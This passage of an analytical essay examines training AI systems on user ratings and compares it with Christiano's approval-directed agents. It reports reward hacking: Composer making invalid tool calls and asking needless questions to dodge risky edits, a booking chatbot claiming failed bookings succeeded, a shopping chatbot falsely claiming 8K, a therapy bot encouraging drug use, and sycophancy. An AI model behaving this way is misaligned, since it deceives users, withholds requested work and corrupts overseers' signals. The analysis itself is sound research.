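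Cursor collects billions of tokens of these interactions, updates Composer, checks the new version on a set of tests, and releases it if there are no significant declines. The cycle takes about five hours. In an A/B test of Composer 1.5, edits persisted 2.28% more often, dissatisfied follow-ups fell by 3.13%, and response times fell by 10.3%.

These improvements are modest. If 80% of edits had persisted before, a relative increase of 2.28% would raise that to about 82%. Cursor doesn't give the original rates or margins of error. Users may also have complained less partly because the agent was faster. As with the GPT-4o update, the test seems to measure much the same things that training rewards.

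Users' reactions are only part of Composer's training. For the later Composer 2.5, Cursor also removed features from working programs and had the model rebuild them, using automated tests as the reward. These tests don't depend on anyone's approval, but Cursor reports that training on such artificial tasks can also cause unexpected reward hacking.

### Avoiding tasks that might go badly

Jackson and colleagues describe two cases of reward hacking. One involved the tools Composer uses to read files and run commands. Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid tool call, so Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail, to avoid a negative reward. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as negative examples.

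Composer also learned to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions, because it couldn't be penalized for code it hadn't written. Cursor wants Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous, but under the reward function, asking further questions never scored lower than editing. The share of responses with edits would have dropped sharply if Cursor hadn't noticed the trend through monitoring and changed the reward function.

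The arithmetic resembles that of Tab. Suppose a good edit earns 1, a bad one −1, and a question or discarded example 0. If an edit has a 40% chance of being good, its expected reward is −0.2, so avoiding the edit pays. With Tab, Cursor wanted the model to hold back in such cases, because a missing suggestion costs the user little. A Composer user has asked for some work, and an unnecessary question wastes her time. The same type of reward can therefore be sensible for one product and harmful for another. (Training on hearts had the opposite effect on Meta AI.)

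Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is harder to get away with when real users are involved, because users who want to get something done are unforgiving. This is plausible for failures that users can see, as in both of their examples, where the user didn't get the work she had asked for. But code that runs well and contains a security flaw would probably persist without complaint until somebody found the flaw. They also argue that if the reward "truly captures what users want", increasing it must lead to a better model, but it is unclear whether the reward does capture this.

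### Accepted code that later proved faulty

Baumann and colleagues found that users kept 69.9% of the agent's code in vibe-coding sessions, where the agent wrote more than 99% of the saved code, compared with 62.6% in sessions where the user and the agent both contributed. Yet a program that scans for risky patterns found 0.47 new security problems per 1,000 lines of saved code in the vibe-coding sessions, compared with 0.15 in the shared sessions and 0.12 where people wrote all the code themselves.

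A reward for code that users keep would have favoured the vibe-coding sessions, although they introduced about three times as many apparent security problems per line. Some of the difference may come from the kinds of project people choose for vibe coding, and security scanners raise false alarms. But users who check code less closely would plausibly keep more of it and miss more flaws.

Other evidence comes from a more formal kind of approval, in which a project's maintainers merge a proposed change (a pull request) into the program. *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (Xia and Miller, 2026) followed merged code in 182 open-source projects. Later changes replaced or removed agents' and people's lines at similar rates, but agents' lines were 49% more likely to need corrections at any given time (95% confidence interval 5% to 112%). After 180 days, bug fixes had changed 4.0% of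 agents' lines and 2.7% of people's. Agents' code also had 1.51 times as many high-severity security warnings per line. Maintainers seemed to revert agents' code more often, but the difference was well within the margin of error.

The result for corrections is disputed. Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, applied Xia and Miller's design to their own data and found that the result depended on how they classified the purpose of each later change. Keyword rules agreed poorly with human labels, while language models agreed with them about as well as a second person did. Xia and Miller used rules first and a language model for the unclear cases, though their labels agreed very well with one researcher's in a sample of 100. The security result is more reliable than the corrections result because it doesn't depend on this classification.

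Rahman and colleagues also found that code from agents working under human supervision, mostly GitHub Copilot, tended to last longer than human code. It may have lasted because it was good or because nobody had looked at it again. For Devin, a more autonomous agent, they found no reliable difference. Differences between agents may matter more than the difference between agents and people, as *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) found on several measures of quality and maintenance after following merged changes for 90 days. *Will It Survive?* (2026) cites a study by Kraishan in which maintainers reverted Devin's changes more often than people's.

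People also replace good code when they add features, so how long code lasts is an ambiguous signal even over months. Composer usually gets its feedback within an hour, which is long enough for users to notice that a program crashes but not to notice most of the problems described in these studies.

Some problems build up slowly across a whole project. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) compared 806 projects that had adopted Cursor with 1,380 similar ones that hadn't. Adopters added three to five times as many lines in the first month, but the gain disappeared after two months. Warnings from code-checking software rose by 30% and the code's complexity by 41%, and both increases lasted. The paper estimates that these problems then slowed later work. The study shows that programmers can go on accepting code that makes their later work harder, but it can't show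 what training on reactions does, because the projects adopted Cursor before it released the Tab model described above.

Developers can also misjudge whether the tool is helping. *Agentic Much?* (2026) summarises an experiment by Becker and colleagues in which developers used Cursor in early 2025, when its agent was much more limited. The developers were selective, accepting only 44% of the code it generated, but they still overestimated how much it helped, and their productivity fell by 19%.

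Checking may still make a difference when people do it. Xia and Miller found that where maintainers merged more pull requests without review, agents' code needed changing sooner relative to human code. Each ten-percentage-point increase in the unreviewed share was associated with an increase of about 6% in the rate at which agents' code needed changing, relative to human code. The result is barely statistically significant, and projects that skip reviews may also be careless in other ways.

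## How these ratings differ from the approval the theory asks for

In Christiano's proposal, an agent takes the action it expects its overseer, Hugh, to rate highest after long consideration. A programmer who runs a change before responding to it comes closer to Hugh than the baker does with her quick thumbs-up. But all the systems described so far differ from the proposal in who gives the ratings, how much thought goes into them, whose approval counts, and how training uses the predictions. These differences limit what we can learn about the theory from these cases. For example, if a chatbot flatters people because its ratings came from an unusual group, that isn't evidence against asking people what they approve of.

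### Who gives the ratings

In a later, more concrete version of Christiano's proposal, the system usually acts without being rated. Occasionally, at random, it submits a description of its proposed action to a human operator, who scores it from −1 to 1. Because the operator's opinion doesn't influence which actions she sees, a modest number of scores is fairly representative of all the actions. Chatbot companies let users choose which replies to rate, and a user's opinion of a reply affects whether she rates it.

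This can reverse the ranking of two kinds of reply. Suppose users describe mistaken plans, and a chatbot either corrects them or agrees with them. 80% of users approve of a correction, and 60% approve of agreement. But people who accept a correction usually just change their plans, while people who resent one complain. People who hear that their plan is brilliant are often delighted, and those who find the praise hollow mostly shrug. With made-up rates for each group, 100,000 replies of each kind give these results:

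| | Correcting reply | Agreeing reply |
|---|---|---|
| Users who approve | 80,000 | 60,000 |
| Share of them who press thumbs-up | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| Thumbs-up | 80 | 180 |
| Users who disapprove | 20,000 | 40,000 |
| Share of them who press thumbs-down | 0.4% | 0.1% |
| Thumbs-down | 80 | 40 |
| Positivity rate | 50% | 82% |

Corrections are 20 points more popular than agreement, but agreement has a positivity rate 32 points higher. A reward model trained on these ratings would score agreement higher, and it would be predicting the ratings correctly. Counting only positive reactions, as Meta did with hearts, would not help, because agreement also gets more than twice as many thumbs-up.

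The general relationship is:

thumbs-up per thumbs-down = (approvers per disapprover) × u/d

Here u is the share of approvers who press thumbs-up and d is the share of disapprovers who press thumbs-down. For corrections this gives 4 × ¼ = 1, and for agreement 1.5 × 3 = 4.5. In the example, u/d is 12 times as high for agreement as for corrections, but anything above about 2.7 times would reverse the ranking, so the example doesn't depend on extreme numbers.

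Collecting more volunteered ratings doesn't solve the problem. With 100,000 correcting replies, the 50% positivity rate has a margin of error of about 8 points. With 10 million, the margin shrinks to less than one point, but the rate is still a misleading 50%. *Biases in online reputation systems*, a survey of research on online ratings, makes a similar point about product reviews, where a larger number reduces noise but may increase selection bias.

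A much smaller random sample does better. If the company picks 1,000 users at random for each kind of reply, and all of them answer, it will find a gap of 20 points in favour of corrections, give or take about 4. But if many people ignore the question, those who answer may again be unusual.

Meta's data on BlenderBot 3 suggest that rates can be this lopsided in practice. Crowdworkers called about 82% of its replies good, yet users gave almost as many thumbs-down as thumbs-up. If users privately agreed with the crowdworkers, about 2.8% of satisfied users would have pressed thumbs-up and about 12% of dissatisfied users would have pressed thumbs-down. These estimates are rough because users and crowdworkers often disagreed. A reversal also requires the rates to differ between kinds of reply. None of the company disclosures described so far gives separate rates for corrections and agreement,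 so we don't know whether a reversal has happened in a real chatbot.

### Ratings missing not at random

Statisticians call data "missing not at random" when the chance of seeing a value depends on the value itself. Researchers who study recommender systems, which suggest songs or films, were working on this problem long before chatbots had thumbs buttons.

Marlin, Zemel and colleagues (2012) directly measured how ratings differ when people choose what to rate, in *Collaborative Filtering and the Missing at Random Assumption*. In 2006 they asked listeners of LaunchCast, Yahoo's internet radio service, to rate ten songs chosen at random from a list of 1,000. They compared these ratings with ones that 5,400 of the listeners had already volunteered. Ratings of four and five stars were many times rarer in the random sample. When listeners had rated the same song both ways, the two ratings agreed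 well, so the difference came mainly from which songs they had chosen to rate.

The comparison let Marlin and colleagues estimate how likely listeners were to rate a song, given their opinion of it. Listeners had volunteered ratings for 22.5% of the songs they would give five stars, 6.3% of four-star songs, 2.7% of three-star songs, and just over 1% of the rest. Part of this gap arose because listeners could steer their stations towards music they liked, so they seldom heard songs they hated. That cause doesn't apply to chatbot users, who have nearly always seen the reply. But listeners also said that their opinion of a song affected whether they rated it. 94% said they rated songs they loved "very often", compared with 78% for songs they hated and 37% for songs they felt neutral about.

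Online shoppers behave similarly. *The polarity of online reviews*, which analysed more than 280 million reviews from 25 platforms, found that people with extreme opinions are more likely to write a review, and that this makes reviews less informative. In one controlled experiment, everybody reviewed the same music CD. Their ratings formed a single peak and averaged well below the CD's ratings on Amazon, which clustered at the two extremes. (People who buy a CD also tend to expect to like it.)

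If chatbot users are like these reviewers, thumbs ratings overrepresent users who are delighted or angry. A sound but unexciting answer would then be at a disadvantage, because most people who approve of it do so mildly and would be less likely to rate it.

### Weighting each rating by its propensity

There is a standard correction for this problem, called inverse propensity weighting. If a group of users presses the button one time in a thousand, each of their ratings stands for a thousand users, so we count it a thousand times. For the correcting replies in the example:

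approvers: 80 ÷ 0.001 = 80,000

disapprovers: 80 ÷ 0.004 = 20,000

This recovers the true approval rate of 80%. The same calculation for the agreeing replies gives 180 ÷ 0.003 = 60,000 approvers and 40 ÷ 0.001 = 40,000 disapprovers, an approval rate of 60%. If we knew how likely each group was to leave a rating, the 380 ratings in the example would measure the gap between the two kinds of reply to within about 10 points, almost as precisely as 380 answers from randomly chosen users.

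Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues (2016), in *Recommendations as Treatments*, tested the weighting method on film ratings. They started with a complete set of ratings and hid about 95% of them, hiding low ratings more often. They compared two systems for predicting ratings. One predicted five stars for some one-star films, and the other made the less serious mistake of predicting five stars for the same number of four-star films. Their true average errors were 0.102 and 0.026 stars, but the visible ratings alone gave 0.011 and 0.173, so the worse system looked far better. Weighting the visible ratings restored the correct figures almost exactly.

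But Schnabel and colleagues knew the propensities because they had hidden the ratings themselves. They distinguish this from cases where users decide what to rate and the propensities have to be estimated. The method also requires every opinion to have some chance of producing a rating. It can't correct for a group of users who never press a button, because there are no ratings from them to weight.

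A chatbot company knows that 99,840 of the 100,000 users who were corrected stayed silent. It doesn't know how many of them approved. The 80 thumbs-up and 80 thumbs-down would look the same in all of these cases:

| Users who approve | Approvers who press thumbs-up | Disapprovers who press thumbs-down |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.1% | 0.4% |
| 50% | 0.16% | 0.16% |
| 20% | 0.4% | 0.1% |

Knowing only the average propensities to rate wouldn't help the company much either. Across both kinds of reply, these are 0.19% for approvers and 0.2% for disapprovers. Weighting by them would put approval at 52% for corrections and 83% for agreement, nearly the same as in the raw ratings. The company needs to know how the propensities differ between corrections and agreement, because that difference reversed the ranking.

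Two recent papers try to solve this problem for language models. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, consider signals such as copying a reply, which have no negative version. A user who doesn't copy a reply may dislike it, or may like it but have no reason to copy it, as in a casual chat. The same is true of a reply without a heart on Meta AI. Their method trains one model to predict whether the user likes a reply and another to predict whether she is in a position to act on it. They prove that the resulting reward model is unbiased if both models' probabilities are correct. This is a strong assumption, because the data only show when a user both liked a reply and was in a position to act on it. The experiments used simulated propensities, so they don't show how well the method would separate these two factors in a real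 product.

In *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, Morandi and Viswanathan (2026) simulated users who were more likely to rate bad replies, using GPT-4's scores in a public dataset as the truth about each reply. The plain average of the simulated thumbs was off by 25 to 43 points. Statistical models given no outside information about how likely users were to rate were still off by 22 to 33 points. When the researchers supplied rough information about how often satisfied users rate and how much more often dissatisfied ones do, the error fell to between 4 and 13 points.

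Morandi and Viswanathan suggest that a company can get this information from its own feedback. This seems too optimistic, since thumbs-up and thumbs-down counts combine people's opinions with their willingness to rate, as the table above shows. Their simulation also assumes that complaints outnumber praise, which fits BlenderBot 3 better than Claude, where about 80% of ratings are positive. They cite a deployed system with 34% positive feedback and a true quality of 83%, but their source is their own earlier filing.

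The radio study offers a more dependable solution. Marlin and colleagues estimated the propensities from about 4,000 random ratings by 400 listeners, then trained a model on about 218,000 volunteered ratings. Accounting for the propensities reduced the model's average error on randomly chosen songs from 1.21 to 0.71 stars. The model did much worse when it learned the propensities during training, even when it started from the estimates, because it tended to treat nearly all the missing ratings as two stars.

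They also found that more flexible versions of the ordinary model fitted the volunteered ratings better but predicted the random ones slightly worse. A chatbot company that tests its reward model only on volunteered ratings could likewise mistake a worse model for a better one.

### How much thought goes into a rating

Even a perfect random sample would measure only what users think when the company asks them. Suppose that, after a few hours with the relevant facts, 90% of users would approve of the corrections and only 30% of the agreement. The random sample's 20-point gap would be in the right direction, but only a third of the 60-point gap among informed users. Weighting could not recover the other 40 points, because the users had not yet changed their minds when they were asked.

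Christiano chose a few hours because he worried that a person who thought for a very long time might end up with different priorities, or even conclude that he was living in a simulation. In a few hours, Hugh can check a fact and still be recognisably himself.

In the concrete version of Christiano's proposal, the operator can also consult as many AI assistants as she needs, including one whose job is to point out faults in the proposed action. For example, an assistant might tell her that a flat loaf is more likely due to only ten minutes of rising than to old yeast. The baker has only the chatbot's reply to go on, unless she looks elsewhere. Cursor's users get something closer to the operator's kind of help when they see their programs fail.

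The timing also differs, since Christiano's operator judges a description of an action before it happens, whereas a user rates a reply after reading it. By then the reply may have changed the user's judgement. In the experiments with quarrels, people who read a reply endorsing their side felt more in the right and rated the reply more highly. Many would probably have said no if the chatbot had asked beforehand whether to take their side regardless of the facts.

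*“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics* illustrates this with human pride. Alex admires Hugh, who values honesty. Alex would love Hugh's praise and might be able to get it by tricking Hugh into thinking him honest. But when Alex considers the trick, he imagines what Hugh would think of it, and the plan loses its appeal. The imagined Hugh judges the plan before the trick can work on the real one. Unless other parts of its training supply such a check, a chatbot trained on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings has none, because its reward depends on how users rate a reply after reading it.

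One weakness of the analogy, which a commenter on the post pointed out, is that nothing corrects the approval Alex imagines if it drifts away from what is actually good. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings do give a company regular feedback from real people, but many of those people have read the chatbot's flattery before they rate it.

### Whose approval counts

Christiano's agent has one overseer, but a chatbot has many users and usually learns from all of them through the same reward model. The baker's next reply therefore partly reflects what pleased other people. In one experiment with simulated users, training a chatbot with users who wanted validation made it more lenient even with posters who asked it to be direct.

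A chatbot that predicted each user's own approval would be closer to the theory in this respect. But the simulated therapy chatbot did roughly this when it learned to encourage drug use only in users whose notes suggested they would welcome it. Its accurate predictions of their ratings led to some of the worst advice in any of the cases. Predicting each person's approval is much safer when they have thought carefully about what they are approving, since few people who want to stay off methamphetamine would endorse advice to use it after thinking it over.

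Hugh could also be the developer. OpenAI chooses how much weight to give the ratings, and it withdrew the GPT-4o update although users in its A/B tests had preferred it. On this view, users' ratings are only evidence about what OpenAI's staff would approve of, and the update failed because this evidence was poor. If Hugh is the user, the prediction of his approval may have been accurate, and the fault lay in his hasty judgement. A company could fix the first problem by relying more on its own staff, but fixing the second would require better-informed users.

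People outside the conversation can't rate the chatbot's replies, even when the replies affect them. If a chatbot tells a user that she owes her sister no apology, the sister can't rate that reply, and neither can the people whose data is exposed when a programmer keeps a chatbot's code with a security flaw. Hugh might consider such people during his few hours of thought if he cares about them, but the proposal doesn't guarantee that he will, so this is a gap in the theory as well as in the ratings.

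### Training to raise the predicted rating

Christiano's basic definition includes maximising predicted approval. The concrete version also trains the system to produce actions that the operator scores highly. This training closely resembles the reinforcement learning that Meta used.

Christiano also describes a stricter version, in which approval guides the agent's internal steps as well as its actions. An ordinary approval-directed agent might make a calculation because it helps predict what Hugh likes, while an internally approval-directed agent makes it because Hugh would approve of making it. Christiano points out that Hugh might mistakenly rate some actions highly because he doesn't understand them. An agent that maximises his approval could find and take those actions, but the stricter kind would not search for them, because Hugh would not approve of the search.

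None of the companies' systems is known to work in this stricter way. Their training rewards the finished reply or code change, which makes whatever internal process produced it more likely. According to the slides for the RLHF Book's *Lecture 9*, trained models amplify biases in people's preferences, such as a taste for sycophancy or long answers. Christiano expected a maximiser to find this kind of error.

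A more recent training method, MONA ("myopic optimization with non-myopic approval"), keeps the maximisation but limits it to one step at a time. As David Lindner of Google DeepMind explained on the AI safety research podcast AXRP (2025), an overseer who thinks about later consequences decides how good each step is. This is meant to stop the system from learning schemes that succeed only after several steps. It would do little about flattery that earns a thumbs-up within a single reply, unless the overseer was better than users at judging flattery.

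### Does a careless overseer produce a careless agent?

Christiano expected approval-directed agents to "fail gracefully". If an apathetic Hugh evaluated proposals only superficially, the agent would "just behave lackadaisically" rather than aggressively pursue a distorted version of his values. Christiano thought people would soon notice, unless Hugh deliberately approved of actions that concealed the mistake. A user who taps a heart when leaving a conversation roughly resembles this Hugh, so the cases allow a rough test of the claim.

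Some of the results look lackadaisical. Meta AI said goodbye to people who had barely started talking and asked them fewer questions, while Cursor's Composer learned to avoid risky edits. But other systems learned active ways to win approval. The simulated booking chatbot claimed that failed bookings had succeeded, and the therapy chatbot identified the users who would welcome bad advice. In the experiment with reading questions, a model learned to argue more convincingly for wrong answers.

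This is probably because superficial raters still prefer some replies to others. If Hugh were apathetic and gave everything the same score, the agent would have nothing to learn from him and might well become lazy. A hurried user can't judge whether the yeast was old, but she notices warmth and confidence, so training on her ratings can make replies warmer and more confident.

This is good evidence against the claim for systems trained to raise their ratings, since lying about a booking is worse than behaving lackadaisically. It doesn't show that such systems become hostile to their users in general. None of these chatbots is known to have tried to raise its ratings by any means other than its replies, such as interfering with the software that records them.

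A defender of Christiano can point out that these systems maximise a reward and are not internally approval-directed, so the cases don't refute the stricter version of his claim. They don't support it either, because nobody has tested it here. The defence also narrows his original claim, which was about approval-directed behaviour in general and came before the stricter version. Christiano first doubted that a search which judges agents only by their behaviour could produce approval-directed agents. He later withdrew that conclusion and aimed at systems trained almost entirely by gradient descent, the method used to train chatbots. The defence therefore fits his first account better than his later one.

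Readers of the proposal have disagreed about whether the stricter version would help. One commenter couldn't see how it would avoid Hugh's errors rather than move them down a level. For example, if a superficial Hugh approved of the step "find wording that people like", that step could still lead to flattery. Another imagined a computer powerful enough to show a simulated Hugh every possible action, and argued that it would find a description that brainwashed him into approving. One reply was that Hugh ought to be smarter than the process that proposes the actions. At Meta the reverse was true, at least in size, since the reward model was much smaller than the chatbot.

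A later debate was about how an agent behaves when its predictor of approval is imperfect. On the optimistic view, an agent that just follows the predictor's advice at each step performs worse when the predictor is wrong, but has no reason to work against anyone. Critics replied that an agent that cares about high evaluations has a reason to seek out plans its evaluator overrates. Defenders of approval-based training answered that other methods face a similar problem, because a developer who mistakenly rewards the wrong thing can instil the wrong values. They added that an evaluator's flaws are acceptable as long as the agent cannot find them.

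Meta's experience supports the critics on one practical point, that an agent doesn't need to search every possible plan to find an evaluator's errors. Its chatbot wrote only four replies to each training prompt, and that was enough for training to reinforce farewells, which were linked to hearts. But training may only have given the chatbot a habit of saying goodbye, without making it seek hearts in any meaningful sense. The two would look the same in these conversations, but the habit might be less dangerous in a more capable system.

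The other defence is that people noticed the fault in GPT-4o and OpenAI reversed the update within days, much as Christiano predicted. This shows that people can quickly notice a blatant fault in a widely used chatbot and that the damage to the model can be undone. It is weaker evidence about approval-directed agents in particular, because a company can restore an earlier version of almost any software. The complaints that led to the reversal also came from people other than the superficial raters, who had liked the update in the A/B tests.

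Christiano's exception for concealed mistakes may also be too narrow. He described a Hugh who deliberately approves of actions that hide a mistake, but users who believe a compliment can help hide one unintentionally. The April update was easy to catch because it praised almost anyone, including people who were joking. A chatbot that flattered only the 2% of users most likely to believe it would have produced far fewer screenshots.

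## Better ways of asking users

A company can change when it asks users for ratings, what it asks them and how it uses their answers, even though it can't give every user a few hours and a team of assistants before she rates a reply. Inviting users at random would make the ratings more representative, but it wouldn't make the raters better informed. Other remedies are meant to collect better-informed ratings or limit the damage from poor ones.

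### Asking after the outcome is known

A user who rates advice on the spot has to guess how it will turn out, and the advice itself influences her guess. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *RLHS* that training on immediate ratings therefore rewards a chatbot for making users too optimistic. They propose showing raters how the advice turned out before asking for a rating.

Waiting for real consequences would be slow and sometimes harmful, so the team simulated them. In their main setting, a shopping chatbot could see the prices and features of three products, and a simulated customer had to ask about them. The customer had a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and bought one product or none. A larger language model played the customer, generated the outcome (such as whether the television had 8K) and judged which of two conversations had served the customer better.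 The team trained some chatbots on judgements made before the outcome was known and others on judgements made afterwards.

They measured the customer's real benefit separately. It was 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying an unsuitable product. For a suitable product, it was the price of the cheapest suitable one divided by the price paid, so paying $1,500 when $1,000 would have been enough scores 0.67. In these results for one small model, both scales run from −1 to 1:

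| What the rater saw | Satisfaction | Real benefit |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation only | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| An outcome simulated by the larger model | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| An outcome simulated by the chatbot's own model | 0.49 | 0.12 |

Training on immediate ratings produced nearly perfect satisfaction but mostly bad purchases. In one example, a chatbot trained this way claimed that two of three televisions had 8K resolution. None of them did, and a chatbot trained with hindsight said so.

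The last row suggests that even a fairly weak simulator helps. Liang and colleagues explain that the simulated outcome doesn't depend on what the chatbot told the customer, so the chatbot gains nothing by making things sound better than they are. But it could still learn the simulator's mistakes. If the simulator wrongly predicted that old yeast always works, training would favour advice to use old yeast.

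The team also tested two chatbots, one trained on immediate judgements and the other with hindsight, on 200 people. Participants rated the chatbot out of five, learned whether any product they had bought met the requirement, and rated the chatbot again. The first chatbot's rating fell from 3.74 to 2.65, while the second's barely changed, from 3.69 to 3.71. The regret rate, based on whether buyers chose to return the product, was 64% for the first chatbot and 23% for the second. An A/B test that used immediate ratings would have shown almost no difference between them.

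People's immediate ratings were correlated with their real benefit for the chatbot trained with hindsight, but there was no significant correlation for the other chatbot. Immediate ratings may therefore be a reasonable guide to users' benefit when a chatbot is fairly honest, but stop being one once the chatbot is trained to earn high ratings. A company that checked its thumbs ratings against later outcomes before it began training on them could be reassured too early.

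The shopping task suits this method unusually well because each customer had one clear requirement. But customers who didn't buy anything learned nothing new, so they couldn't give a lower rating to a chatbot that had wrongly discouraged them from buying a suitable product.

How long a company should wait depends on how slowly the consequences arrive. Liang and colleagues derive a limit on how much the unseen future can change a comparison. Suppose each day's consequences count γ times as much as the previous day's. After N days, the share of what is at stake that the rater may still not have seen is:

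unseen share = γᴺ⁺¹

If each day counts 10% less than the day before (γ = 0.9), about 4% of the total weight falls after the first 30 days and remains unseen. If each day counts only 1% less (γ = 0.99), the unseen share is 73%. A month is long enough to judge advice about baking a loaf of bread, but may be far too short to judge advice about a marriage.

Asking real users later has other drawbacks. The company has to reach them again and connect their answers to the original conversation, which would be hard under Anthropic's promise not to combine feedback with a user's other chats. Outcomes also depend on luck, so a baker may mark down good advice because her oven broke. Simulation avoids these problems, but a simulator that shares the chatbot's biases could predict that an angry message to a partner will end well.

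### Asking when the user seems unhappy

A company can also choose when to ask for feedback. Hancock, Bordes and colleagues (2019), in *Learning from Dialogue after Deployment*, built a "self-feeding" small-talk chatbot that estimated the user's satisfaction on a scale from 0 to 1. When the estimate was above 0.5, the conversation continued, and the user's message became an example for the chatbot to imitate. When it was lower, the chatbot wrote "Oops! Sorry. What should I have said instead?" and the answer became training data.

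The estimate relied mainly on the user's response, since a message like "What are you talking about?" is a clear sign that the chatbot has made a mistake. Trained on only 1,000 rated examples, the classifier caught 84% of the mistakes, and 84% of its alarms were correct. The team also tried asking the user whenever the chatbot was unsure what to say. When they required at least half of the alarms to be correct, this method caught only 4% of the mistakes.

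With the new data, the chatbot picked the right reply from 20 candidates more often. Its accuracy rose from 30.3% to 39.7% when it had started with 20,000 examples of human conversation, and from 44.7% to 46.3% when it had started with 131,000. On average, 20,000 answers to the chatbot's question helped about as much as 60,000 ordinary messages from satisfied users, probably because each answer addressed a mistake. The drawback was that the question interrupted the conversation, and the chatbot then asked the user for a new topic.

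This method misses satisfied users who have been misled. If a chatbot falsely tells a user that it has booked her flight, she thanks it, the classifier detects a happy customer, and the chatbot doesn't ask her for feedback. Raising the threshold would add users who seem slightly less pleased, but the most thoroughly deceived users might be the last to be asked.

A partial solution is to ask some satisfied users too. Suppose a company asks one in ten unhappy users and one in a thousand happy ones. If everyone it asks responds, it can weight the answers accurately because it chose the sampling rates, whereas Hancock and colleagues' rule never asks happy users. But the user whose booking doesn't exist will report no problem until she gets to the airport, so the company would also need to ask her later.

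### Reading what users write

Users often comment on a reply without being asked. In *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024) labelled conversations from a public collection of chats with 25 models. After removing offensive and non-English ones, they found explicit feedback in 77 of the remaining 223, about a third, though they report the share as roughly 30%.

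Calling this feedback "explicit" overstates how clear it is. Of the 101 pieces of feedback, 37 were repeated or rephrased requests and 24 were requests for clarification. In 31, the user told the model it was wrong, and only nine were praise. A rephrased request may just mean the user thought of a better question.

Praise is also rare in a larger collection of over a million ChatGPT conversations. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) used a language model to classify users' messages. It labeled 26.5% as new attempts at a request that included some feedback, and 1.25% as expressing praise or satisfaction. About 80% of thumbs ratings of Claude were positive. Differences between the products may explain part of the gap, but users also have a practical reason to write a correction, because it may get them a better answer.

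Users can let a chatbot's errors pass without comment, however. Don-Yehiya and colleagues point to a sample of 100 conversations with the self-feeding chatbot, in which annotators marked 48 errors but only 11 instances of feedback. Software also struggles to recognise the feedback that users do give. Their method found 58 of the 101 pieces they had labelled by hand, along with 76 false alarms, though some of these were debatable.

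Researchers disagree about how useful such feedback is for training. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) had a stronger model rewrite replies that users had complained about, either using the complaint or starting again from the original request. They then trained smaller models on the new replies. With one of these models and one set of conversations, using the complaints raised the score on a test of short questions from 6.38 to 6.86 out of 10, but lowered the score on a test of harder, more detailed requests from 28.0 to 23.4. The model had scored 26.0 on the harder test before this training.

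They suggest that a model trained to guess unstated wishes may follow clear instructions less closely. Some complaints also apply only to the person making them. If a user asks for a pasta recipe and then adds that it should be vegan, a vegan recipe is right for her but may not be what other users who ask for pasta want. Liu and colleagues found a more serious problem with praise. In one of their two datasets, many of the prompts that led to praise were attempts to get round the model's safety training, in which users encouraged it to help with harmful tasks.

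Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) responded in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* that researchers had been measuring the benefit badly. They asked models to improve replies with and without the user's complaint. On real conversations, including the complaint raised the share of problems fixed from 70% to 89% for a strong model and from 26% to 53% for a small one. For the cases where only the version written with the complaint fixed the problem, they had another AI model choose the better version. It picked the fixed one only 34% of the time for the strong model's replies and 54% for the small model's, seemingly because it was swayed by improvements in style.

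This is a good reason to distrust some of the earlier negative results, but it doesn't show that training on complaints works, because the study involved no training. On the real conversations, the automatic measure of whether a problem had been fixed agreed only weakly with a human annotator's judgment. A problem also counted as fixed when the new reply addressed the user's complaint, so if a user wrongly insisted that salt feeds yeast, a reply that agreed with her could count as a success, unless the filter for generally useful feedback had removed her complaint.

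The study also shows that a bare thumbs-down leaves out useful information. The researchers planted errors in replies and asked the small model to correct them. It fixed 49% with no feedback, 60% when told only that the reply was wrong, and 81% when told how to fix it.

Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, train directly on the user's next message, without turning it into a rating. They ask how likely each token of the reply would have been if the model had already seen that message:

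signal = log(probability with the message ÷ probability without it)

In one example, a user asks whether water is wet and requests a yes-or-no answer. The chatbot answers yes, then repeats the claim as a full sentence. The user replies that she wanted only yes or no. Suppose the probability of the extra words was 0.8 before the complaint and is 0.1 when the complaint is included in the chatbot's context. The signal is then log(0.1 ÷ 0.8), or about −2.1, so training makes those words less likely next time.

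Kleine Buening and colleagues trained four small models on 14,000 real conversations. Most scores rose slightly. The largest gain was one model's rise from 37.9 to 46.1 on a test of general helpfulness, but that model's score on difficult maths and coding questions fell from 9.0 to 7.8.

Under idealised assumptions, they show that this method maximises the reward of the user in the conversation, so the model can also learn from her mistakes. For example, a chatbot might tell a user that she owes her sister an apology, and she might reply that her sister started it. If the model tends to give way when users object, it will assign its original criticism a lower probability after seeing her reply. Training then makes the model less likely to offer such criticism even when no one has objected.

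### Limiting what a rating can do

If users' approval is unreliable, a company can give it a smaller role. Han and colleagues suggest rewarding hearts only when the helpfulness score is also high, which would make helpfulness a condition. Of the two replies about bread, users preferred Reply B, but Reply A was more accurate, scoring 0.9 against 0.7. If the developer rejects any reply that scores below 0.8 for accuracy and then picks the one users like most from the rest, it will choose A however much users like B.

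The accuracy condition has to apply to each reply. If a chatbot only needs an average accuracy of 0.8, it can score 1.0 on maths questions and 0.6 on personal ones, where it can flatter people about their plans. A condition on the average works much like a weighted sum whose weight adjusts automatically.

Requiring each reply to meet a minimum accuracy score has weaknesses too. Accuracy above the minimum isn't rewarded, so a well-liked reply that scores 0.81 is preferred to a less popular one that scores 0.99. The requirement also depends on a reliable accuracy score, which is hard to get when a user asks whether her partner is treating her badly. Developers could instead choose the most accurate reply among those that few users are likely to complain about. Training would then stop rewarding more pleasing replies once complaints were rare enough.

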